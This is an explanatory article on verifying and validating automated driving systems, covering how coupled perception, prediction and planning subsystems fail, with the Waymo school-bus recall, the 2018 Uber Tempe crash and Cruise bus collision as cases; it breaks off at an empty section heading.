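# Formal verification and validation of automated driving systems with interacting subsystems

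## What an automated driving system does, and what verifying and validating it mean

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving of a road vehicle under stated conditions. Its work is divided among four subsystems. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the road and the objects on it, prediction estimates what other road users will do next, planning chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof. Validation means showing that the specified system suits its real use and surroundings.

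The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering society wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. Choosing the destination is not part of the task. A system that can perform the entire task on a sustained basis is an ADS and belongs to Level 3, 4 or 5 of SAE's scale. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself when the trip cannot continue. A Level 2 system may steer and brake across a whole city, but it is not an ADS because a driver has to supervise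 it throughout.

### One moment of driving

Suppose a car with an ADS is driving along a city street at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 28 metres ahead. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. Perception detects her in the data, labels her as a pedestrian and estimates her position and velocity. Prediction uses these to generate one or more paths she might follow over the next few seconds, most of which cross the car's lane. Planning compares the car's possible courses with those paths and selects one that brakes the car to a stop. Control converts that course into brake pressure. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this chain as the classical design, with an additional component that locates the car, usually by comparing sensor data with a stored map.

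A fraction of a second later, the sensors take another reading. The pedestrian has moved and the car has slowed, so the gap is closing more slowly. She may also have seen the car brake and either stopped or hurried on. The vehicle's actions change what it senses next, which makes this a closed loop. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, therefore treats the four functions as one closed-loop software system.

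In a closed loop, an error in one subsystem can affect all the others. If planning brakes late, the next readings show a closer pedestrian and a faster car than if it had braked on time, which makes the scene harder for every subsystem to handle. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the same effect in programs that learn to drive by copying people. Once such a program strays from the behaviour it copied, it enters situations rare in its training data, and its errors can compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. Open-loop evaluation cannot detect this build-up because it scores a component on recorded data, where the component's output does not affect what follows.

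A little arithmetic shows how the subsystems share responsibility for the outcome. A car moving at speed v, which starts to brake after a delay τ and then slows at a constant rate b, needs a stopping distance of

vτ + v²/(2b).

If the delay is half a second and the car decelerates at 6 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road, it travels 7 metres before the brakes act and 16 metres while they do, and stops 5 metres short of the pedestrian. With a delay of one second, it would need 30 metres to stop and would hit her at about 17 km/h. The outcome depends on the total delay, and the extra half-second could come from a detector that waits for several images before it reports an object, a predictor that initially forecasts that she will stay on the kerb, a planner that updates its plan too rarely, or the brakes.

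### Learned parts and hand-written parts

Engineers usually train perception components on data. Nobody has found a set of written rules that reliably picks pedestrians out of camera images, but a neural network can learn to do so from many labelled examples. Most prediction components also learn from data, in the form of traffic recordings.

Planning is more mixed. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), path planning in modular systems relies mostly on rules, which adapt poorly to varied real roads. The same paper reports frequent use of Markov decision processes, which weigh each action by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, for decisions such as whether to yield or go. Control remains largely conventional engineering, with equations of vehicle motion and a controller whose response an engineer can calculate. Hybrids are also common. For instance,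 a neural network may propose points for the car to pass through, and an optimiser with an explicit model of the car's motion may then refine them.

Several companies have moved away from this division of labour towards end-to-end systems, which train everything between the sensors and the driving output together. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. The version in customers' cars needs a supervising driver and so is not an ADS in SAE's sense, but Tesla's robotaxi pilot uses the same architecture. End-to-end systems still perform the four functions. Guan and colleagues point out that many keep internal stages for objects, maps and predicted motion but, unlike older systems, train all of those stages for the final plan. Joint training can remove mismatches between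 modules, but it also makes a failure harder to trace to one part, and the network can learn shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own speed and route and too little on the camera images.

### Operating conditions and specifications

Any claim that an ADS is safe refers to its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and along prescribed roads. Only Level 5 has no such limits. ISO has a standard for writing down an ODD, which iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* summarises as a hierarchy of operating conditions with static and dynamic attributes.

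The edge of an ODD can be blurred. One of SAE's examples is a motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade over a short stretch, the system can rely on its map or follow the car in front, but if they stay faint for longer, it has to request that the person in the car take over. The system therefore has to determine whether it is still inside its domain, using the same sensors and perception that the poor conditions may be degrading. The University of York's guidance *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* requires a developer to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot demonstrate enough safety may have to restrict the conditions further.

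The ODD defines where and when the system drives. The specification defines what it must do there, for example, "whenever a person is in the car's path and further away than its stopping distance, the car shall stop before reaching that person." SAE's levels are no substitute for such a statement, because SAE expressly sets no performance requirements for them. The label "Level 4" describes who does the driving but not how well.

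### Verification and validation

A car can meet its specification and still be dangerous. Suppose the specification consists of the sentence just quoted, a requirement to brake fully within half a second whenever a person comes into view in the car's path, and a requirement to obey the speed limit. The car passes a parked bus at the legal 50 km/h, and a child runs out from behind the bus 12 metres ahead. The car brakes fully after half a second and hits the child at about 41 km/h. It has still met its specification, because it met the requirements on braking and speed, and the requirement to stop did not apply to a child who was never further away than the stopping distance while in view.

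This car would correctly pass verification. The fault is in the specification, which doesn't account for people hidden by a parked bus. A clause about hidden people might have required the car to pass the bus at 30 km/h, a speed from which it stops in 10 metres. Checking the software more carefully against the written requirements would not have exposed the gap. Finding it required comparing the requirements with real streets, which is part of validation.

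Two ISO standards divide the risks along a similar line. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, explain that ISO 26262 deals with known risks from component failures, such as a broken sensor. It does not cover dangers that arise from complicated surroundings, and from the system's reaction to them, when nothing in the vehicle has failed. ISO 21448, titled "safety of the intended functionality", addresses these dangers, which include the child behind the bus. Its goal is to minimise unsafe situations, both those developers know about and those they do not. The unknown situations leave validation without a natural end point, because a developer can check every clause of a specification but has no list of the clauses that are missing.

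### Proof, testing and statistics

Evidence that an ADS is safe comes in three main kinds, and they answer different questions.

A formal proof covers all behaviours of a mathematical model. The stopping-distance formula above is a simple example. If the delay never exceeds τ, the deceleration never falls below b and the person does not move towards the car, then a car that starts more than vτ + v²/(2b) away stops in time. This covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance without testing any of them. Practical methods extend the idea to much more complex models. Zhao and colleagues list model checking, which examines the possible behaviours of a system against a specification; theorem proving, which derives safety from stated axioms; and reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a vehicle could reach.

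A proof does not show that the model resembles the car and the street. On ice, for example, the deceleration falls below b, so the theorem is still true but no longer applies. People are especially hard to model. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that testing and simulation alone cannot establish that an autonomous robot is correct, so they recommend formal methods. But their survey leaves out detailed models of human behaviour, which they considered beyond what formal methods could then handle.

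Testing runs the real system, or a simulation of it, through chosen cases. It needs no equations for the neural network, because it runs the network itself. The main limit is the number of possible cases. If six quantities describe the pedestrian's crossing (her distance and walking speed, the car's speed, the light, the grip of the road and the width of the lane) and each takes ten values, there are already a million combinations, and a parked bus or a second pedestrian would add more. Passing a test does not guarantee that the system will handle untested cases. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring coverage as the number of distinct tests passed divided by the minimum number that the ODD requires. They concede that this optimistically assumes the field has agreed how much of the domain a single test represents. The result of a simulated test also carries over to the road only as far as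 the simulated sensors, vehicles and people behave like real ones.

Statistical evidence is a rate, such as crashes per million miles, with an uncertainty. It comes from the complete vehicle in real traffic and requires no model or list of cases, but it can remain weak for a long time. If a fleet drives one million miles without an injury crash, we can conclude, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only that its true injury-crash rate is below about three per million miles. The rate also depends on which miles the fleet drove. Zhao and colleagues warn that a large total can mislead when most of it comes from repeated trips on quiet highways. A rate also doesn't identify the causes of past crashes or predict those that might occur in a new city or with a new software version.

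The same review scores formal methods, simulated tests and road tests from 0 to 10. The scores are the reviewers' judgement, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. Formal methods do best on covering the range of situations and worst on realism. Road tests do best on realism but can hardly reach rare, dangerous situations. Simulation falls in between. This is a good reason to use all three, and regulators have begun to ask for a mixture. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. A proposal to the same forum, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for virtual, track and real-world tests, monitoring after deployment, and a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that covers the entire dynamic driving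 task.

### Safety of the whole, evidence about the parts

The pedestrian's safety depends on the complete loop, from sensors to brakes and back to the sensors, but most of the evidence about an ADS concerns its individual parts. This is because separate teams build the parts, each part has a clear technical goal, and a team can score a new detector overnight on recorded images, while a trial of the whole car requires vehicles and staff and takes months.

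Correct results about each subsystem may not show that the whole system is safe. Suppose one team proves that the planner always stops the car in time if perception reports a pedestrian within half a second. Another team tests the detector and finds that it recognises pedestrians in 99 per cent of images. Even if both results are correct, they do not show that the car will stop in time, because the proof depends on a limit on delay and the test measured a proportion of images. Evenly scattered misses would only occasionally delay detection by a tenth of a second, but if the missed 1 per cent consists of every image of one woman in a dark coat, the car will not brake for her.

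Guan and colleagues find such mismatches throughout modular systems, such as detectors tuned to scores that have little to do with planning and predictors whose forecasts the planner cannot use well. Two functions that each behave acceptably alone can also produce a dangerous result when they operate together, which engineers call feature interaction. Driving the complete car exposes these effects only in the situations it happens to encounter.

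## How a change in one subsystem alters the behaviour of another

In the autumn of 2025, driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In Texas, where most of the publicly reported cases occurred, drivers must stop for a school bus's flashing red lights and swing-out stop sign, and remain stopped. According to Waymo, its cars stopped or slowed but then set off again too early because the company had changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions.

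### The school-bus recall

Waymo reported the fault in December 2025 to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. Waymo's fifth-generation ADS already had features to keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software determined that the car might be in the way of such a vehicle, it moved the car on. This is sensible at an ordinary bus stop, where the car may be blocking a bus that is trying to pull out.

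The software release of 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting at a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove on. The new method may have forecast more often that a stopped bus was about to leave, but the recall report does not give that much detail.

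Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first event it knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers analysing a rise in such events identified the behaviour and wrote a correction. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The company's Safety Board reviewed the matter on 2 December, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall, which Waymo filed on 10 December.

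The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, so the recall required no further repairs. The company linked 12 citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, to the behaviour and reported no collisions. It said the sensors and the functions for avoiding people kept working while a car drove past a bus. With the fix, the ADS no longer prioritises making way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on.

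NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and away along the bus's left side. The Atlanta incident and one in Waymo's chronology both happened on 22 September, but the Atlanta car stopped and the other slowed to 5 mph, so they may be separate incidents. NHTSA thought there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

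### Violations after the fix

Most of the public evidence comes from Austin, where cameras on school buses film cars that fail to stop. The city's school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, a letter it sent to Waymo in November 2025. Five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district. Some of those five may have involved cars still running the old software, since the update did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November. The old software cannot explain a violation on 1 December, when a Waymo passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January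 the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account of a school bus incident in Austin in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car approached the bus from the opposite direction on East Oltorf Street and was the first vehicle to stop for it. After three other vehicles had passed the bus, the Waymo sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the worker wrongly answered "No"; the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo then drove past the bus, as did the vehicle behind it, without a crash.

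This case does not fit the explanation in the recall. The car moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer, and the NTSB does not report that the software had concluded the car was in anyone's way. The question suggests that the software had not established whether the signals were on, which would be a perception problem. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The recall may not explain all of the earlier cases either. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman objects that in many of the incidents the Waymo neither stopped nor visibly slowed, whereas the recall describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off. Both accounts may be right. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the recalled behaviour when the district had counted 19 violations, so some may have had another cause. Koopman also speculates that a move to end-to-end learning may be behind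 the problem.

Waymo seems to have looked for problems in perception too. Koopman quotes a Waymo statement that it and the district had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". Testimony filed with the Oregon Legislature includes a press report of a four-hour session in which Waymo tested two of its cars with seven school buses from different manufacturers. The official who supplied the buses said two or three more violations happened afterwards.

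To find the cause of each violation, an investigator would need to know what every subsystem was outputting at the time. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA requested much of this information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, including video of each incident synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. It also asked how Waymo detects stopped school buses and when a remote worker may let a car proceed. These records could help distinguish between the possible causes. If perception classified the bus's lights as off, the rule for school buses may never have applied. If perception classified them as on and the planner moved the car anyway, the conflict of priorities may have remained after the fix.

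In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as also wanting to "identify the causes" of the later reports. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, says NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

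Without that total and the dates, "most" is hard to interpret. The new software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, while the investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. If there were 14 incidents in the nine weeks and 16 in the next 35 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 70 per cent. The fix could therefore have removed one cause and left others in place.

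Waymo replied to the query that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging if correct, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* adds that the company promised to answer NHTSA's questions and supported further discussion of how recalls should work for software that keeps changing.

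In December 2025, Waymo believed that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman disputes this with a rough comparison. Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars in Austin had 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, whereas he puts the figure for human drivers at around 1 per 100. But a robotaxi may spend far more of the day on the road than a private car and so meet more school buses. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses, and NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in a December letter.

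### Coupling and feature interaction

Coupling is a dependence through which a change in one subsystem alters the behaviour of another. Let f be the prediction software, which turns a scene x into a forecast f(x), and let g be the planner, which turns that forecast into a manoeuvre g(f(x)). If a new release replaces f with f′, the car performs g(f′(x)), which may be a different manoeuvre even though nobody has edited g. The planning team's tests will miss the difference if they feed g stored forecasts from the old predictor, because every test will then give the same result as before.

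Coupling between subsystems can be intentional. A planner that ignored its forecasts would be useless, and engineers improve a predictor to make the planner act differently. But the same dependence can also cause unwanted changes in the planner's behaviour.

The failure that Waymo described was also a feature interaction, because it arose only from the combination of the rule for stopping at school buses, the feature for making way and the new prediction method. As far as Waymo knows, the rule and the feature had not produced this behaviour together with the old prediction method. Without the feature for making way, a new forecast would not have caused a waiting car to move. If the school bus had instead been an ordinary city bus trying to pull out, moving on could have been correct.

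### Five mechanisms

Coupling can arise when the signal between two components changes its meaning or its distribution. The meaning changes if, for example, a predictor that used to estimate whether a bus will move now estimates whether its driver wants to move. The distribution changes if the definition stays the same but some values become more or less frequent. Suppose a predictor gives the probability that a stopped bus will pull out within five seconds, and the planner makes way whenever this exceeds 0.5. In 1,000 encounters with school buses that are loading children, the old predictor goes above 0.5 twice and the new one 40 times. The new predictor may still be more accurate overall, because such buses are a tiny part of traffic. But engineers chose the threshold to suit the old predictor, and with the new one the car wrongly goes 20 times as often in these encounters. A check of the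 data format would not detect this, because the signal is still a number between 0 and 1.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that, in machine learning generally, "changing anything changes everything". They argue that a learned model mixes its inputs, so if the values of one input shift and engineers retrain the model, the weights on all the other inputs may change too. This is an exaggeration if taken literally, since most changes leave most behaviour much as it was, but engineers cannot safely assume which behaviour will stay the same.

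Features can also compete for priority. A school bus with its signals on belonged to two of Waymo's categories, vehicles to stop for and vehicles to keep out of the way of. A car cannot stay stopped and move away at the same time, so the software needed a rule for which category took precedence. The fix supplied one for this pair, but each such rule affects other situations. For example, the software also needs to determine whether a car waiting at a school bus should stay or clear the road when an ambulance comes up behind it. If separate teams settle such questions one pair at a time, they can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so no order satisfies every decision when all three apply.

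Correcting an error in one component can also cause problems if engineers have tuned another component to compensate for it. Suppose a detector always reports pedestrians as one metre closer than they are. The planning team wants the car to stop three metres from a person, so after trials on the test track they set the planner to aim for a reported gap of two metres. If the perception team later removes the detector's error, the planner still aims for two metres, and the car stops a metre closer to people than before. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem with models that learn to correct the output of other models. Once several such corrections depend on each other, improving any one model can make the whole system worse, so engineers may be unable to improve the models separately.

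Timing can couple subsystems even if all their outputs are correct. For example, a planner might discard any forecast that arrives more than 100 milliseconds after the sensor reading and instead extrapolate everyone's current motion. If a new predictor takes 80 milliseconds on a quiet street but 120 at a crowded crossing, where it has more people to process, the planner loses its forecasts in the places with the most pedestrians, even though the predictor's average time may look acceptable. Components that exchange no data can also delay each other if they share a processor. A new road-sign network may slow the pedestrian detector, although a data-flow diagram would show no connection between them.

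Finally, subsystems can affect each other through the road. Suppose a new planner lets the car creep forward while it waits near a school bus. The children see it move and hold back, so the bus stays longer than usual. The predictor then assigns a higher probability to the bus being blocked, so the planner moves the car further forward to clear the way, and the children hold back again. An open-loop evaluation would miss this. Sculley and colleagues warn of similar hidden loops between software systems that share no data but influence each other through the world. Human drivers can also be part of a loop. In the January case in Austin, the vehicle behind the Waymo followed it past the bus. Its driver may have taken the Waymo's movement as a sign that it was safe to go, but four others had already passed without that cue.

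### Why listing interactions by hand fails

Engineers can look for dangerous interactions by listing a car's features and examining every combination. For n features there are n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples, so 20 features give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At half an hour each, the pairs would take one engineer 95 hours and the triples another 570 hours (about 14 working weeks). In total, 20 features have 1,048,555 combinations of two or more.

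The list also needs constant revision. When a release changes one of the 20 features, the 19 pairs and 171 triples that contain it need to be checked again. Adding a twenty-first feature creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples.

Engineers can rule out many of these combinations as harmless. For example, the feature that unlocks the doors at the end of a trip is never active at the same time as the one that merges onto a motorway. But this rules out fewer combinations for driving than it might for other software, because every feature that influences the car's motion has to act through the same path and speed. Any two such features that can be active in the same scene could conflict.

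Each pair of features also needs several tests, because whether stopping for a school bus conflicts with making way depends on where the car is, which way the bus faces, what is behind the car and what the predictor outputs. With only ten variations for each pair, 190 pairs become 1,900 cases. Test results can also become outdated. An engineer who examined this pair before August 2025 might have seen the car wait correctly and approved it. That approval would have been right for the software of the time, but a change to a third part made the pair dangerous. In an end-to-end system, even listing the features is difficult, because a behaviour such as making way may have no separate piece of code.

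### What could not be foreseen and what was not checked

Failures of this kind are often called unpredictable, which can mean that nobody could have foreseen them or just that nobody checked for them.

Much of the failure behind the recall was foreseeable. Traffic law requires a car to remain stopped for a school bus while its signals are on. Waymo's design also treated school buses as priority vehicles, so the car could have reasons both to stay stopped and to make way for the same bus. The feature for making way depended on judgements about other vehicles, which a new prediction method was likely to affect. To foresee the problem, it was enough to ask whether a car with the new release would stay stopped until the bus turned off its signals, without knowing how the new predictor would respond to a particular bus.

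This question is easy to identify after the event, but beforehand it was one of many that a careful engineer could have asked, and the count of triples shows how many there might be. A change narrows the search. Engineers who are about to replace the predictor can list the features that use its output and test them in situations where the law leaves a driver no discretion, such as red lights, level crossings and stopped school buses. This is much less work than examining every triple, and a simulator could do it for each release. However, the engineers need a complete list of the features that use the predictor, and Sculley and colleagues warn that software often has "undeclared consumers", components that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge.

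Even the right test can miss a rare failure. If a car wrongly drives on in 1 of every 100 stops at a school bus, 20 independent test stops have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing it. A 95 per cent chance requires about 300 stops. The tests also have to include the conditions that trigger the failure. Waymo reported that cars had moved on for the sake of "another priority vehicle", a situation that a test with one bus and one car would never produce. Similarly, a session in a car park might show whether a car recognises the lights on seven kinds of bus but reveal little about its behaviour in traffic.

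It is unclear which of these explanations applies to Waymo. The recall report describes no tests of the August release, and says only that validation was successful for the hotfix. In its December letter, NHTSA asked for all relevant tests and their results, along with every relevant design change since March 2020. If Waymo never tested the August release at a signalling school bus, it missed an obvious check. If it did and the cars passed, the tests were too few or left out the conditions that mattered.

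Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour by the end of October, within about six weeks of the first known event. This suggests that ordinary engineering methods could find it, but the engineers could study real failures, which nobody could do in August. Some details were probably unforeseeable. Nobody can work out from the code of a large learned predictor exactly which arrangements of buses, cars and children will produce a wrong forecast. Similarly, no one could have predicted that the remote worker would wrongly answer "No" on that January morning, but some remote worker was certain to give a wrong answer eventually. A designer could prepare for that, for instance by requiring a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus.

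A developer can also limit the harm from failures it has not foreseen by restricting where and when its cars drive. Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its ODD once the violations began to accumulate. The cars could have avoided bus routes at school times and come to a safe stop if they met a bus anyway. The Austin district similarly asked Waymo to halt service during pick-up and drop-off. In an email on 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo declined the district's request. In 2026, however, Waymo restricted freeway driving because of a separate fault in freeway construction zones until it could find and address the causes, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA. Such restrictions protect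 people even when the diagnosis is incomplete. Halting service at school times in Austin would have kept the cars away from loading buses in the weeks after the November update, when Waymo had corrected one cause but the violations continued.

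## Crashes traced through perception, prediction and planning

Outsiders do not know what each subsystem was outputting when Waymo's cars drove past the school buses. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, investigators published much of this output, some of it at intervals of a tenth of a second. Less is public about three later collisions, two involving General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise and one involving Waymo, but it is enough to trace most of the steps from sensing to braking.

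### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. An experimental ADS was driving the car, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last seconds from the car's recordings, and the table below condenses its timeline.

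| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | – | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane | None |
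| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer round to the right |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

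The radar detected the woman when the car was still about 110 metres away. Uber had limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. Braking 2.2 seconds before impact would have been just early enough, so the ADS had more than three seconds after detection to decide to brake.

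It failed to do so because of how perception and prediction worked together. The predictor used an object's goal and its tracking history, meaning the positions where the ADS had already detected it. The goal depended on the object's label. For example, the predictor expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. Whenever perception changed the label, the predictor stopped using the history. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other", assumed the object was stationary, and treated it as an obstacle only if it lay directly in the car's path.

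The system could not calculate a velocity from one position, so each time it gave the woman a new label, it treated her as an object with no known motion, even though she was walking steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the predictor combined that history with the goal of following the lane and forecast that she would travel along the left lane instead of crossing it.

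The failed assumption was that an object's past positions are no longer useful once its label changes. Perception changed the label repeatedly while the woman kept walking in the same direction, so her past positions were still useful. The assumption might be reasonable if perception rarely changed labels and did so mainly after confusing two different objects. A simpler predictor that ignored labels and extended her past positions in a straight line might have forecast the collision seconds earlier.

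Perception never labelled her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the predictor gave such pedestrians no goal. It could still extrapolate their motion if perception kept labelling them as pedestrians, so a correct and steady label might have been enough even without a goal.

The planner received a usable warning only 1.5 seconds before impact, when the object was partly in the car's lane. It planned a path around the object, but 0.3 seconds later the object was fully in the lane and steering around it was no longer possible. The ADS then registered an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression, which held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while the system checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would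 make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay compensated for perception errors, but it also applied when perception was correct.

After that second, the ADS would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, which is what it planned to do in Tempe. The forecast came so late that little time was left for stopping, and braking at once would not have reduced the car's speed much under Uber's limits. The car was about 22 metres from her when suppression began. By a rough calculation, braking then would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35, or to about 23 if the deceleration had been allowed to build up four times as fast, as Uber permitted after the crash.

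The Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off, as they always were when the ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo had considered them incompatible with the ADS because the Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and could misread Uber's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. The engineers had foreseen this feature interaction and prevented it by disabling the Volvo's systems, which also removed a backup that did not depend on Uber's labels.

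The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB's finding about the operator is compatible with the technical account, which explains only why the ADS did not stop the car.

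Uber later changed the predictor to keep an object's history when its label changed. It also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and left the Volvo systems on, with a new radar frequency and rules for which system had priority. Uber reported that a later version of the software, run on the sensor data from the crash, identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is weak evidence because Uber had made the changes with this crash in mind. It also tested them together, so the result does not show which of them mattered. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

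### San Francisco, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) attributes the crash to prediction. The car's perception had detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead. When the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one, and shortly afterwards the bus slowed. The software kept calculating that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

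The rear section of an articulated bus does follow the front, but the mistake was to keep relying on a forecast for the front section after the car's sensors could no longer detect it. Because the sections are joined, the front must be slowing if the rear is, so a predictor could have used the visible rear section to correct its forecast for the hidden front. It is unclear from the recall report whether the car had measured the rear section's deceleration correctly, so a perception error may also have contributed.

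A delay of this kind quickly reduces the gap between two vehicles. If a car is following a bus, both are travelling at 8 metres per second (18 mph), and they brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by 8 metres for every second the car starts braking late.

The behaviour came from a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. According to Cruise, it could occur only if the ADS first perceived both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hid the front one, and the bus slowed close to the car within a few seconds. None of these conditions is unusual on a street with articulated buses, but a test would have needed all three in the right order to reveal the behaviour. Cruise updated every car two days after the crash, and the recall covered 300 copies of the ADS.

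Waymo had a similar problem that December in Phoenix, when one of its cars hit a pickup being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. Another Waymo hit the same pickup a few minutes later. The company said its software had incorrectly predicted the towed vehicle's motion (Cuthbertson, 2024, *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall*).

### San Francisco, October 2023

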